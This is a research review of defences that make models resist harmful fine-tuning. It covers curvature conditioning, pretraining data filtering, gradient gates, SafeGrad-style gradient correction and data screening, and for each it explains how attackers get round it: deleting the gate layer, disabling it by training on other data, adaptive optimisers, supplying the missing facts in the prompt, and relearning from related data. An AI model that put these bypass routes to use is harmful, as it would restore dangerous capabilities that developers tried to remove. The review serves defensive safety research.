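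Zheng and colleagues then tried two nonlinear image classifiers, ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The benign task was classifying images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which both classifiers had already learned to do. The "harmful" tasks were identifying car models and guessing the country where a photograph was taken.

| Network and blocked task | Harmful condition number | Benign condition number | ImageNet accuracy |
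|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% to 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% to 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% to 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% to 83.2% |

The separation also held in deep networks, though ResNet18 lost between three and six points of accuracy. In a separate comparison, both networks also learned to identify cars more slowly than networks trained with the rival methods. The condition numbers are rough because memory limits forced the researchers to estimate them from batches of 100 images, too few to cover every direction in the features. The benign result is also for the task that the penalty protected, so it doesn't show how quickly the networks would learn a harmless task that the developer had not planned for, such as recognising lorries.

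### A limit on separation

The paper doesn't give a general limit on how far an extractor can separate two datasets, but its formula for the Hessian is enough to derive one. Assume that θ is invertible and that both datasets spread at least a little in every direction. For any direction v, compare the two spreads:

r(v) = (vᵀK_Hv) / (vᵀK_Bv).

The largest and smallest values of this ratio, μ_max and μ_min, are the extreme generalised eigenvalues of the two covariances. Now take any direction u in the features, with length 1. The harmful curvature in that direction is

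uᵀθᵀK_Hθu = r(θu) · uᵀθᵀK_Bθu,

which is the benign curvature in the same direction multiplied by a number between μ_min and μ_max. The largest harmful curvature is therefore at most μ_max times the largest benign one, and the smallest harmful curvature is at least μ_min times the smallest benign one. Dividing gives

κ_H ≤ (μ_max / μ_min) κ_B,

where κ_H and κ_B are the condition numbers with the extractor in place.

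In the first example, the spread ratios are 4 and 1/4, so the harmful condition number can be at most 16 times the benign one. The extractor diag(2, 1) reaches this limit. A developer who knows both covariances can always reach it by choosing θ so that the benign loss curves equally in every direction.

Reaching the limit doesn't always make the harmful task slower than it was before. When K_H = diag(10, 1) and K_B = diag(5, 1), the limit is a factor of 2, which the raw inputs already reach because their condition numbers are 10 and 5. If the benign condition number stays at or below 5, the harmful one stays at or below 10, so we can't improve on the raw inputs even though the two covariances aren't proportional.

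The limit is most restrictive for closely related subjects. Suppose that the ratio between the spread of hazardous and ordinary virology features stays between 1/1.2 and 1.2 in every direction. The harmful condition number can then be at most 1.44 times the benign one. The extractor could make both tasks slow or both fast, but harmful training would need at most about 44% more steps than benign training in the worst case. Subjects as different as virology and economics might allow a much larger difference, but its size depends on the particular model's features and can't be inferred from the subject names.

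A large limit doesn't necessarily help the developer either. It can come from a single direction in which the harmful inputs hardly vary. Making that direction very flat would raise the condition number without hindering an attacker whose task doesn't depend on it.

### The same inputs with different labels

With squared loss, the formula for the Hessian does not include the correct answers, Y, so two tasks with identical inputs have identical Hessians and condition numbers, whatever θ is. The condition number would therefore be the same for identifying gender and identifying profession from the same biographies, even though MLAC largely blocked one and not the other.

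The account misses this difference because the condition number describes the worst case, and a task's labels determine whether that case occurs. Consider two tasks with the same inputs, a Hessian of diag(16, 1) and a learning rate of 1/16. If a task's initial error lies entirely along the first direction, a single step removes it. If it lies entirely along the second, cutting it to 1% takes about 71 steps. A developer who knew roughly which answers an attacker would train on might be able to choose an extractor that places them in the flat directions and the benign answers in the steep ones.

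This would not help with the vaccine and weapons groups in the second section, which have identical inputs and labels. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) suggests separating such users by giving some of them a secret. The developer trains mainly a chosen subset of the model's weights and releases the model without revealing which ones. Authorised users receive the list and can fine-tune properly, while everyone else has to train all the weights, which the method is meant to make unstable. The two groups would then train differently, so their results could differ. Evidence that this works is thin. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the experiments were small and that some of the reported scores were near chance with and without the protection, which makes it hard to tell how much the method reduces performance.

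### From linear probes to language models

Linear probing with gradient descent is a very restricted attack. An attacker with the weights of a linear model could solve for w directly, and the condition number would then affect only numerical accuracy. They could also use an optimiser that adapts to curvature. In the two-feature example, dividing each part of the gradient by its own curvature would solve the harmful task in one step. Rosati and colleagues tried three such optimisers on language models. None overcame SpecDef at high settings, but two were often better than Adam at undoing earlier defences. Zheng and colleagues achieved increases in condition number that are tiny compared with SpecDef's multipliers, so optimisers that adapt to curvature would probably remove much of their effect.

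Full fine-tuning also changes the feature extractor θ. In a linear probe with squared loss, θ and the Hessian stay fixed, so the condition number at release describes the whole run. In a language model, the user can train θ too, and training might gradually remove the poor conditioning that was supposed to slow it down.

The Hessian also explains why gradients can turn during training, as Springer and colleagues warn. After a step of size η, the gradient changes from g to approximately

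g − ηHg.

If the Hessian H links two directions, a gradient that starts along one will turn partly toward the other. Suppose g = (1, 0), η = 0.1, and the rows of H are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The next gradient is (0.9, −0.05), so the second weight begins to move although its slope was initially zero. In a linear probe, the developer can predict this turning from a fixed H, but in a language model H changes during training.

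The condition number may also be a poor guide to how quickly models this large can be fine-tuned. Springer and colleagues note that neural networks typically have a few directions of high curvature and many with almost none. Their condition numbers are therefore already enormous, yet people fine-tune them in a few dozen steps, presumably because most tasks don't need the flattest directions. To be useful, the theory would have to predict which directions the harmful task needs and whether benign tasks need them too.

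Even with such a theory, the developer would have to find suitable weights. Sakamoto and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem on a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. They tried to increase the curvature by gradient descent while preserving the network's outputs, but no run did both, across 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. Suitable weights do exist for this network, because rescaling the two layers by hand produces them, but an attacker can easily reverse the rescaling. Zheng and colleagues had an easier task with their image classifiers because they needed only a moderate increase in the condition number for one dataset, changed only the last part of each network, and did not require its outputs to stay the same.

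## Separating by subject domain

A developer who separates updates by direction or curvature has to predict how an attacker's training will move the weights. It is easier to specify what the attacker wants the model to know. If the harm lies in an identifiable subject, such as making viruses more transmissible or exploiting software flaws, a developer could block training on that subject and let people train the model on everything else.

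Separating by subject suits capability acquisition, where the attacker wants particular knowledge. Refusal removal isn't tied to one subject, since the attacker wants the model to comply on theft, drugs, fraud and anything else it declines to discuss. Filtering the training data seems to work better against scientific knowledge than against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues, who trained the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, suspect that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the data. They also attacked models that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text, and those models did not consistently withstand fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

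### What *Deep Ignorance* removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They built a filter by having a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the strict version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, removing 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a second model checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored nearly half of them. The researchers deliberately designed both versions to err towards removing too much.

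O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful uses). A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they used two harder versions. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version that hides the list of options. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on 53 exam subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

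The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than unfiltered models with other safeguards, but concede that 10,000 steps is still not a lot. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the larger obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

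This result and the retraining experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues may both be right, although they seem to conflict, because the two attacks measured different things. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found that the filtered model took only slightly longer to retrain than the unfiltered one, but they trained on exam questions and scored the model on the same questions, so the attacker already had the answers. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text and then asked questions about the subject. A model can learn a set of answers quickly without knowing much about the field.

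Neither experiment shows how well a filtered model learns harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models, as released, on high-school and college biology as examples of knowledge worth keeping. They left out virology and medical genetics, the harmless subjects closest to what the filter removes, because those overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. They also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but only to see whether the hazardous knowledge would come back. Nobody fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on a harmless subject such as immunology and compared how fast they learned.

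### Missing knowledge and obstructed gradients

Suppose a dangerous subject consists of 1,000 separate facts. A model that has learned them all but has a safeguard against using them may output all 1,000 after fine-tuning on 50, because the fine-tuning only has to undo the safeguard. A model that was never trained on the facts will learn the 50, plus whatever follows from them, and the attacker has to supply the rest. A higher learning rate or a better optimiser can overcome an obstructed gradient, but it can't supply facts missing from the data.

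The WikiText experiment fits this account. O'Brien and colleagues ran it on both the filtered models and unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though Wikipedia articles don't teach hazardous biology, so the unfiltered models must already have had the knowledge. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not change.

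As noted earlier, premise 3 doesn't cover filtering, which obstructs attackers by giving them more to teach the model. The same burden falls on any legitimate user whose task relies on what the filter took out. Let F be the set of facts removed, A the facts an attacker needs and B the facts a benign user needs. The extra learning is then

attacker: |A ∩ F|, benign user: |B ∩ F|,

where the bars count the facts that two sets share. If the attacker needs 500 facts of which the filter removed 450, a vaccine group needs 500 of which it removed 200, and an economist needs none of them, their extra burdens are 450, 200 and 0. What counts here is overlap in content, which can be large or small whatever the cosine between the gradients.

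A user can easily bypass filtering by putting the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered hazardous questions well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such passages. The weakness helps legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher can paste in a paper instead of retraining the model. It is also less serious than it may seem, because an attacker who can find the right passage could read the answer there.

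### Drawing the line inside a dual-use subject

The size of B ∩ F depends on how cleanly a filter can separate hazardous material from other material. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) compared how a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model represents hazardous biology questions and ordinary virology questions from a general exam. They plotted the model's internal state for each question along the two directions of greatest variation. Of the virology questions, 43% fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. The plot shows only two of 5,120 dimensions, so questions that overlap on it could still be far apart in others. But the direction that best separated the hazardous questions from the harmless ones was nearly the same as the plot's main axis, so the choice of axes doesn't fully explain the overlap.

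Their method, Token Inoculation, keeps the knowledge and controls when the model uses it. During further training, they insert a special marker before hazardous sentences, then train the model to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The table compares this with RMU, the older unlearning method from the previous sections, and with ordinary refusal training. The first two columns are multiple-choice scores, and the last two are scores on virology questions without answer options.

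| Method | Hazardous biology, correct | Biology and general subjects, correct | Virology, correct | Virology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 21.7% | 48.2% |

(Scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as wrong.)

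Token Inoculation separated the two kinds of question best, but it still refused almost a third of ordinary virology questions. Lee and colleagues also found that models refused more selectively when they kept more of their hazardous knowledge, which suggests that a model needs to know a subject to judge which questions about it are dangerous. A filtered model may therefore be worse at telling them apart. Lee and colleagues assume that a company keeps the model on its own servers and controls the marker. None of this protects open weights, because anyone who downloads them can insert the marker or train the refusals away.

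The line between hazardous and benign text also depends on whether a filter sorts sentences or whole documents. Lee and colleagues scored each sentence in a sample of the WMDP hazardous documents for how close its wording was to manipulating pathogens or to clinical medicine. At the threshold that worked best for multiple-choice questions, they marked only 40.5% of the sentences. This figure doesn't measure how much of the text is dangerous, because the threshold is a choice and the scoring is a rough keyword method. Still, O'Brien and colleagues took their list of terms from the same collection and discarded whole documents, so their filter probably removed a good deal of clinical material too.

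Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to separate hazardous from harmless knowledge using the geometry of the model's internal states. The method uses pairs of questions from the same field, one hazardous and one harmless. It finds the directions that account for 95% of the squared length of the internal states on the harmless questions, then allows unlearning to act only on inputs at right angles to them. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, these protected directions took up 8% of the dimensions on average. This leaves most dimensions free for unlearning, but they are useful only if the hazardous knowledge depends on them.

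The results suggest that gradient descent mostly doesn't separate hazardous knowledge from general knowledge. Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it still answered every harmless request. Any response that wasn't a refusal counted as a success, so this doesn't show that the harmless answers were correct. Yet its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Granite-4.2-3B's score on that test fell much further, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its general knowledge score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti reports that wherever hazardous knowledge dropped substantially, general ability dropped too.

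So the method separated refusals and left the knowledge largely in place. It had almost no effect on SmolLM3-3B, which already refused very little. The paper reports that the edited Qwen model resisted relearning for 100 steps, but its score started only about one point below the original model's, so there was very little to relearn.

### Filtered biological models

Biological models offer a cleaner test than text models because each protein or genome is labeled with the organism it comes from. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as text models learn from words. At each model size, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they trained one model on all the data and others with various groups of viral proteins removed.

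At release, the models trained without viral proteins did worse on those proteins but had evidently still learned about others. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein, scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements (1 is a perfect match and 0 no relationship). In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the score on viral proteins by 0.124. On non-viral proteins, the largest model scored about 0.23 higher than the smallest, with or without this filtering.

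The effect of removing the data was not durable. Maiwald and colleagues restored average performance on viral proteins by fine-tuning on the removed data, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, at least threefold between the two largest models, so a much larger model might be expensive to restore. The estimate leaves out the work of collecting data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, but less reasonable for subjects where data is scarce.

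Fine-tuning on permitted data also restored some of the ability that the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a second set of viral tests, the fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. A legitimate user could therefore partly undo the filter without meaning to, because some of what a model learns about proteins in general also applies to viruses.

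*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured how far relearned knowledge spreads. It used Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. After less than an hour of training on some species from a genus of viruses, using one high-end chip, the model could predict the genome of an unseen species from that genus about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Predicting an unseen genus was much harder. Long training reduced the model's perplexity by about 20% in one family of viruses and made no significant difference in another.

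A model regains removed knowledge easily from data on close relatives and much less easily from data on distant ones. If a developer excludes only a short list of dangerous species, the model will recover much of the missing knowledge from related species. Excluding a wide margin around the list protects better but makes the model less useful to people who study the harmless relatives. Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2's internal representations already held information about viral mutations before any fine-tuning. A simple linear predictor using those representations did about as well as a model trained without the filter, so Evo 2 had evidently learned some of the excluded knowledge from the permitted DNA.

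Text is probably harder to divide by subject than sequences are. A paper on vaccine design may discuss transmissibility in one paragraph and dosing in the next, and neither paragraph is labeled.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion weights, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Anyone can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Moonshot measured the effect of the removal with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

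The released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the uncut version had gained over K3, or about five sixths. The cuts look more effective if we compare failure rates, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The released model was still far better at hacking than K3, even though its developer had tried to limit that ability.

General coding skill may explain much of this. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out where it breaks, and write and debug a program, all of which ordinary programming tasks teach. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as having the same base as K3 and differing mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning (training by reward) across hundreds of kinds of task. If that's right, the cuts came after pretraining, and the new training could build on anything K3 had learned about hacking from its original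 data. That would make the case quite different from *Deep Ignorance*, where the models never saw the material.

We can't tell from the three scores how much of the performance came from general skill, old knowledge, or hacking material that the cuts missed. We would need a version with less programming practice, or one with a filtered base, to find out. The scores also describe the model only at release. They don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points, or whether a security company could still train the model to find and patch flaws as quickly as it could have trained the uncut version. The second question is hard for a subject block because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers.

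Removing the capability matters more when a model's refusals are weak. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits when British and American government evaluators asked. An attacker using K3 therefore didn't need to remove refusals, and K3's skill was the only limit. But the attacker can also choose another model. Moonshot reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, slightly more than K3.1 Pro.

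### How close the benign tests come

A defence that blocks fine-tuning on one subject should interfere least with learning distant subjects and most with learning neighbouring ones, so how good it looks depends largely on which benign task is used to test it. The table lists the benign tasks that researchers have used alongside closer ones that the same studies did not test.

| Defence | What it blocks | Benign fine-tuning in the tests | Closer task left untested |
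|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Hazardous biology and chemistry | Economics | Ordinary virology or toxicology |
| SEAM | Unsafe answers | Sentiment, news, school maths, exam subjects, harmless prompts that sound dangerous | The same prompts with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA |
| Gradient-Sealed Unlearning | Facts about invented authors | Economics | Facts about other invented authors |
| Pretraining filter (O'Brien and colleagues) | Hazardous biology | Wikipedia articles, to see whether the hazard returned | Speed of learning immunology or virology |

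Learning to classify the sentiment of a sentence takes almost no new knowledge, because a chat model already understands the sentence and fine-tuning mostly teaches it which label to print. School arithmetic requires more reasoning but hardly any facts about the world. Economics does require knowledge but, as noted earlier, has little in common with what these defences block. Success on these tasks shows that a defence, unlike SpecDef, does not block all training, but it is little evidence that a vaccine group could still fine-tune the model for its work. The limit derived in the previous section also implies that curvature is least able to separate subjects whose data is most alike, and these studies have tested such subjects least.

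A better test would use a series of subjects increasingly close to the blocked one, such as economics, cell biology, immunology and ordinary virology. Researchers would fine-tune the defended and undefended models on each subject and count the steps needed to reach the same score. A slowdown in the defended model that appeared only at virology would not matter to most biologists, but one that began at cell biology would mean the developer had made the model worse for a whole science. O'Brien and colleagues have released both filtered and unfiltered models, so testing pretraining filters this way would not require training a new model from scratch.

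One result from the protein models gives a reason to run this test. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model with 650 million weights on the removed viral proteins and measured how much computation it needed to recover performance on each group. It needed 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations) for proteins from pathogens of concern, and 4.1 to 4.6 for those from unclassified viruses and phages, which infect only bacteria. In this run, the mostly harmless group therefore took about three times as much computation as the dangerous one. The training data mixed all the groups together, so somebody who trained on phages alone might do better.

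## Separating individual examples during training

Filtering by subject happens before release and can't affect the data that users add later. A defence could instead check each training example as it arrives and block the gradients of harmful ones. But it would have to recognise harmful examples and stay in place throughout training.

### A gate on the gradient

Huang and colleagues' gate is a fixed layer after the last Transformer layer, followed by an adapter that reverses the fixed layer's effect on the output.

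The developer first runs about 100 harmful questions and answers through the model and records the hidden states, the model's internal representations at that point. The developer then finds the directions that these states hardly use, and constructs a matrix W that keeps only the part of a state in those directions. For each new example with hidden state h, the layer computes the ratio

r(h) = |hW| / |h|.

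Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and the harmful examples use only the first two, so that W keeps only the third. The state (3, 4, 0) has a ratio of 0 and looks like the harmful examples. The state (3, 4, 12) has a ratio of 12/13, or about 0.92, and does not. During training, the gate follows this rule:

gradient passed back = 0 if r(h) ≤ τ, and the full gradient otherwise.

The developer chooses the threshold τ before release. The layers before the gate learn nothing from a blocked example.

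In the original design, the gradient was supposed to vanish without such a rule. The fixed layer multiplies the state by a number, hWhᵀ, that is close to zero for harmful examples, so the layer's slope is also close to zero. But the adapter cancels this effect. If the state is a single number, the layer cubes it and the adapter takes the cube root. At an input of 0.1, the layer's slope is 0.03 and the adapter's is about 33.3. Training multiplies the two slopes, which gives 1, so the gradient passes through unchanged. The gradient vanishes only when the input is exactly 0, and then the adapter can't recover the state. The explicit rule therefore has to block the gradient, and it is an instruction to the training software, separate from the function that the weights compute.

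Huang and colleagues built six gated models from two base models and three sets of harmful data, then fine-tuned the last five Transformer layers on harmful examples. They set each threshold at the highest ratio among the developer's own harmful examples. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests the model answered after the attack.

| Model and harmful data | Harmful examples blocked | Safe examples passed | Harmful answers, no gate | Harmful answers, gate |
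|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 100% | 100% | 55% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmfulBench | 100% | 100% | 29% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 100% | 79% | 21.5% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 100% | 100% | 74% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmfulBench | 100% | 100% | 37% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 100% | 69% | 78% | 3.5% |

The perfect blocking rates follow from the set-up. The developer already had the attacker's examples and set the threshold high enough to block them all. Every trained layer also came before the gate, so the attack produced no gradient and left the model unchanged. The safe-pass rates are more informative, because nothing in the set-up guaranteed them.

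### Mistakes near the threshold

The gate blocked 21% of safe examples in one BeaverTails setting and 31% in the other. The developer used 200 harmful examples for BeaverTails, 100 to build W and 100 more to set the threshold, and 100 in total for each other dataset. The threshold must cover the highest ratio, so one unusual harmful example can raise it for every example. BeaverTails also contains safe answers, which Huang and colleagues describe as harder to separate from harmful data than Alpaca's ordinary instructions.

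Covering more kinds of harm makes this worse. Each added harmful example rules out more directions, until none is left that all the harmful examples avoid. This happened after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. Beyond that point, Huang and colleagues use the directions in which the harmful states are smallest. On Qwen3-14B, with a threshold that blocked 95% of the harmful BeaverTails examples, a gate built from about 200 harmful examples let all the safe ones through, but a gate built from 500 let through only a little over 60%.

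Blocking an example is also worse for a user than slowing it, because extra training steps can't make up for a gradient of zero. The errors probably won't be random. If they were, losing 31% of a large dataset might not matter much, but a hospital training a model to discuss overdoses could lose most of its data while a games studio loses none.

The gate can also miss harmful examples. If it misses 5% of them, an attacker with 2,000 still gets 100 through, which is all that one early attack on refusals needed. Huang and colleagues warn that updates from the missed examples can gradually change the hidden states until the gate misses more.

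Training on other data can disable the gate. Huang and colleagues continued training a gated Qwen3-14B on data unlike the examples they had used to set the threshold, which they kept fixed. At a learning rate of 0.00004, the gate still blocked every harmful example, but the share of safe examples it let through fell from 79% to 59%. At 0.0003, it let through every example, safe or harmful. An attacker might therefore be able to train on harmless data at a high learning rate until the gate fails, then switch to harmful data.

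That attack would leave the gate in place, as Huang and colleagues' threat model requires, but an attacker with ordinary open weights can delete it. The fixed layer and its adapter together leave the model's output almost unchanged, so deleting both restores the original model with no loss of ability. Huang and colleagues suggest merging the adapter into a neighbouring part of the model to make it harder to remove, but have done only a preliminary study. Their results show that a gate can sort some examples well while it is in place, but the model would have to be released in a way that prevents the gate from being removed.

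### Correcting the gradient in a fine-tuning service

A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can guarantee this, because it controls every training step. SafeGrad, the method by Yi and colleagues described in the first section, relies on that control. When the user's gradient, g_user, conflicts with the safety gradient, g_safe, it replaces the user's gradient with

g′ = g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / |g_safe|²] g_safe.

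It then adds g_safe, normally with a weight of 1, and takes a step against the total.

For example, let g_user = (4, −7) and g_safe = (1, 2). Their dot product is −10 and |g_safe|² is 5, so SafeGrad adds 2 × (1, 2) to the user's gradient and gets g′ = (6, −3), which is perpendicular to g_safe. Adding the safety gradient gives (7, −1). To a first approximation, a step of size η along this total lowers the safety loss by 5η and the user's loss by 35η. The same step along the sum of the two original gradients, (5, −5), would lower the user's loss by 55η but raise the safety loss by 5η.

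The conflict in this example is much stronger than in real data. The cosine reported earlier for entirely harmful data was −0.16, and at that value the correction removes less than 3% of the gradient's squared length. The small loss of performance on ordinary tasks is therefore unsurprising. The table gives averages for Gemma-3-4B over five datasets per task, in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful.

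| User's task | Unsafe answers, ordinary training | Unsafe answers, SafeGrad | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 49.4% | 4.0% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| News topics | 42.0% | 3.9% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| School maths | 33.2% | 3.8% | 60.0% | 66.2% |

Part of the protection comes from the safety gradient. When 20% of the sentiment data was harmful, ordinary training led to 54.1% unsafe answers, and mixing safety examples into the user's data reduced this to 32.7%. SafeGrad reached 11.7% when it trained the model on fixed safe replies, and 4.4% when it instead trained the model to match the original model's full range of word probabilities on the safety prompts. Simple mixing also gives the safety data less weight, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the correction. The best version used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as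 ordinary training.

The harmful examples, the safety examples and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails or an expanded version of it. A real attacker's data might be less like the company's safety set.

SafeGrad also doesn't classify individual examples. It averages the gradients of ten at a time and checks only whether the average conflicts with safe replies. A text on hazardous virology might not conflict with them, so the model could learn the subject and still refuse to discuss it. That may be acceptable while the company keeps the weights private, but anyone who obtained them could remove the refusals.

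*SPARD* (2026) describes a related method that takes the user's step first. It then makes a corrective step along the safety gradient only if the safety loss is above a set limit.

When the fine-tuning and safety gradients conflict, *NeuronGuard* picks one at random, removes the part that opposes the other, and adds the two together. In the example above, half of such steps would match SafeGrad's. In the other half, the safety gradient would change to about (1.6, 0.9), for a total of about (5.6, −6.1), and the safety loss would rise by about 6.5η, which is more than it would rise from adding the original gradients.

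Treating the two goals equally makes more sense when the user's data is harmless, as it was in the paper's experiments. Those experiments tested resistance to jailbreak prompts and to attacks that switch off individual neurons. A Llama model reached 92% accuracy on sentiment with the random correction, compared with 59% with no correction and 66% when both gradients were corrected at once. This is evidence that the method protects the user's task from the safety training, but *NeuronGuard* does not test it on harmful fine-tuning data.

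### Screening the data first

A company can also score a customer's examples before training and remove the riskiest. This matters even when customers are honest, because some harmless data weakens a model's refusals. Two unrelated methods for doing this are both called DataShield.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, look for examples that would make a model more compliant. They take 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and calculate the average difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of answer. This gives a compliance direction, v, which they scale to length 1. The score of a training example is

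score = (h_target − h_own) · v,

where h_target is the average internal state for the answer in the training data and h_own is the same for the model's own answer. (To save time, they replace h_own with the state at the end of the prompt.) A high score means that the training answer is further in the compliant direction than the model would go by itself.

They took 10,000 examples from each of two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and removed the 20% with the highest scores. The table shows how often models then answered harmful requests from a test called DirectHarm4.

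| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After training on all the data | After training on the filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

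Filtering helped every time but prevented only 29% to 86% of the increase in harmful answers. With Dolly, every model was still far less safe than before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the models trained on filtered data did on ordinary tasks, or what happens after removing a random 20%.

*DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes both comparisons. The researchers score examples with three models, then fine-tune other models on the filtered data. After training on all of Alpaca, Phi-3-medium answered 62.0% of one set of harmful requests. Removing random examples reduced this to 59.1%, and removing the riskiest reduced it to 17.2%. Removing the riskiest examples barely changed the model's score on general instructions, which fell from 68.2% to 67.8%. Keeping the examples but leaving their risky passages out of the loss lowered harmful answers to 11.2% and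 the general score to 67.3%.

An average score can hide how unevenly a filter affects different users. Zhang and colleagues found that high-risk examples were more often brainstorming and open-ended questions, with longer answers, and that low-risk ones were more often classification and information extraction. One of the highest-risk examples they print is a request for the model's views on parenting. A filter like this would remove little training data for a company that sorts invoices, but perhaps a great deal for one building a writing assistant.

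Screening is harder when harmful and harmless examples look alike. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,000 insecure code examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The researchers took models that had become broadly harmful after training on the insecure code, and scored each example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of the models' harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time with a Qwen model, where chance is 50%.

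A filter would make many mistakes even at 86.5%. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that catches 95% of the insecure examples would also discard about 53% of the secure ones. At 60.4%, it would discard about 90% of them.

A less strict filter can still be useful. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight high-end chips. Removing the 20% of examples most similar to unsafe answers reduced the success of one jailbreak attack by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' abilities. The discarded examples included arithmetic word problems and direct coding tasks, which some users would want.

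A company running the training can correct some of these errors by asking the customer about doubtful examples and restoring those it removed by mistake. A threshold built into released weights can't be corrected this way.

### Using labels before release

Developers of open-weight models control the original training, so they can separate examples at that stage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that sets aside some of a model's weights for material the developer wants to remove. When an example is labeled hazardous, the method sets the gradient for the other weights to zero, so the example changes only the set-aside weights. On some ordinary examples, it switches the set-aside weights off, which trains the rest of the model to work without them. The developer can then delete the set-aside weights before release.

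*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, the method blocks the update to the part of the model the developer will keep and doubles the update to the part the developer will discard. An example the detector misses can still train the part the developer keeps.

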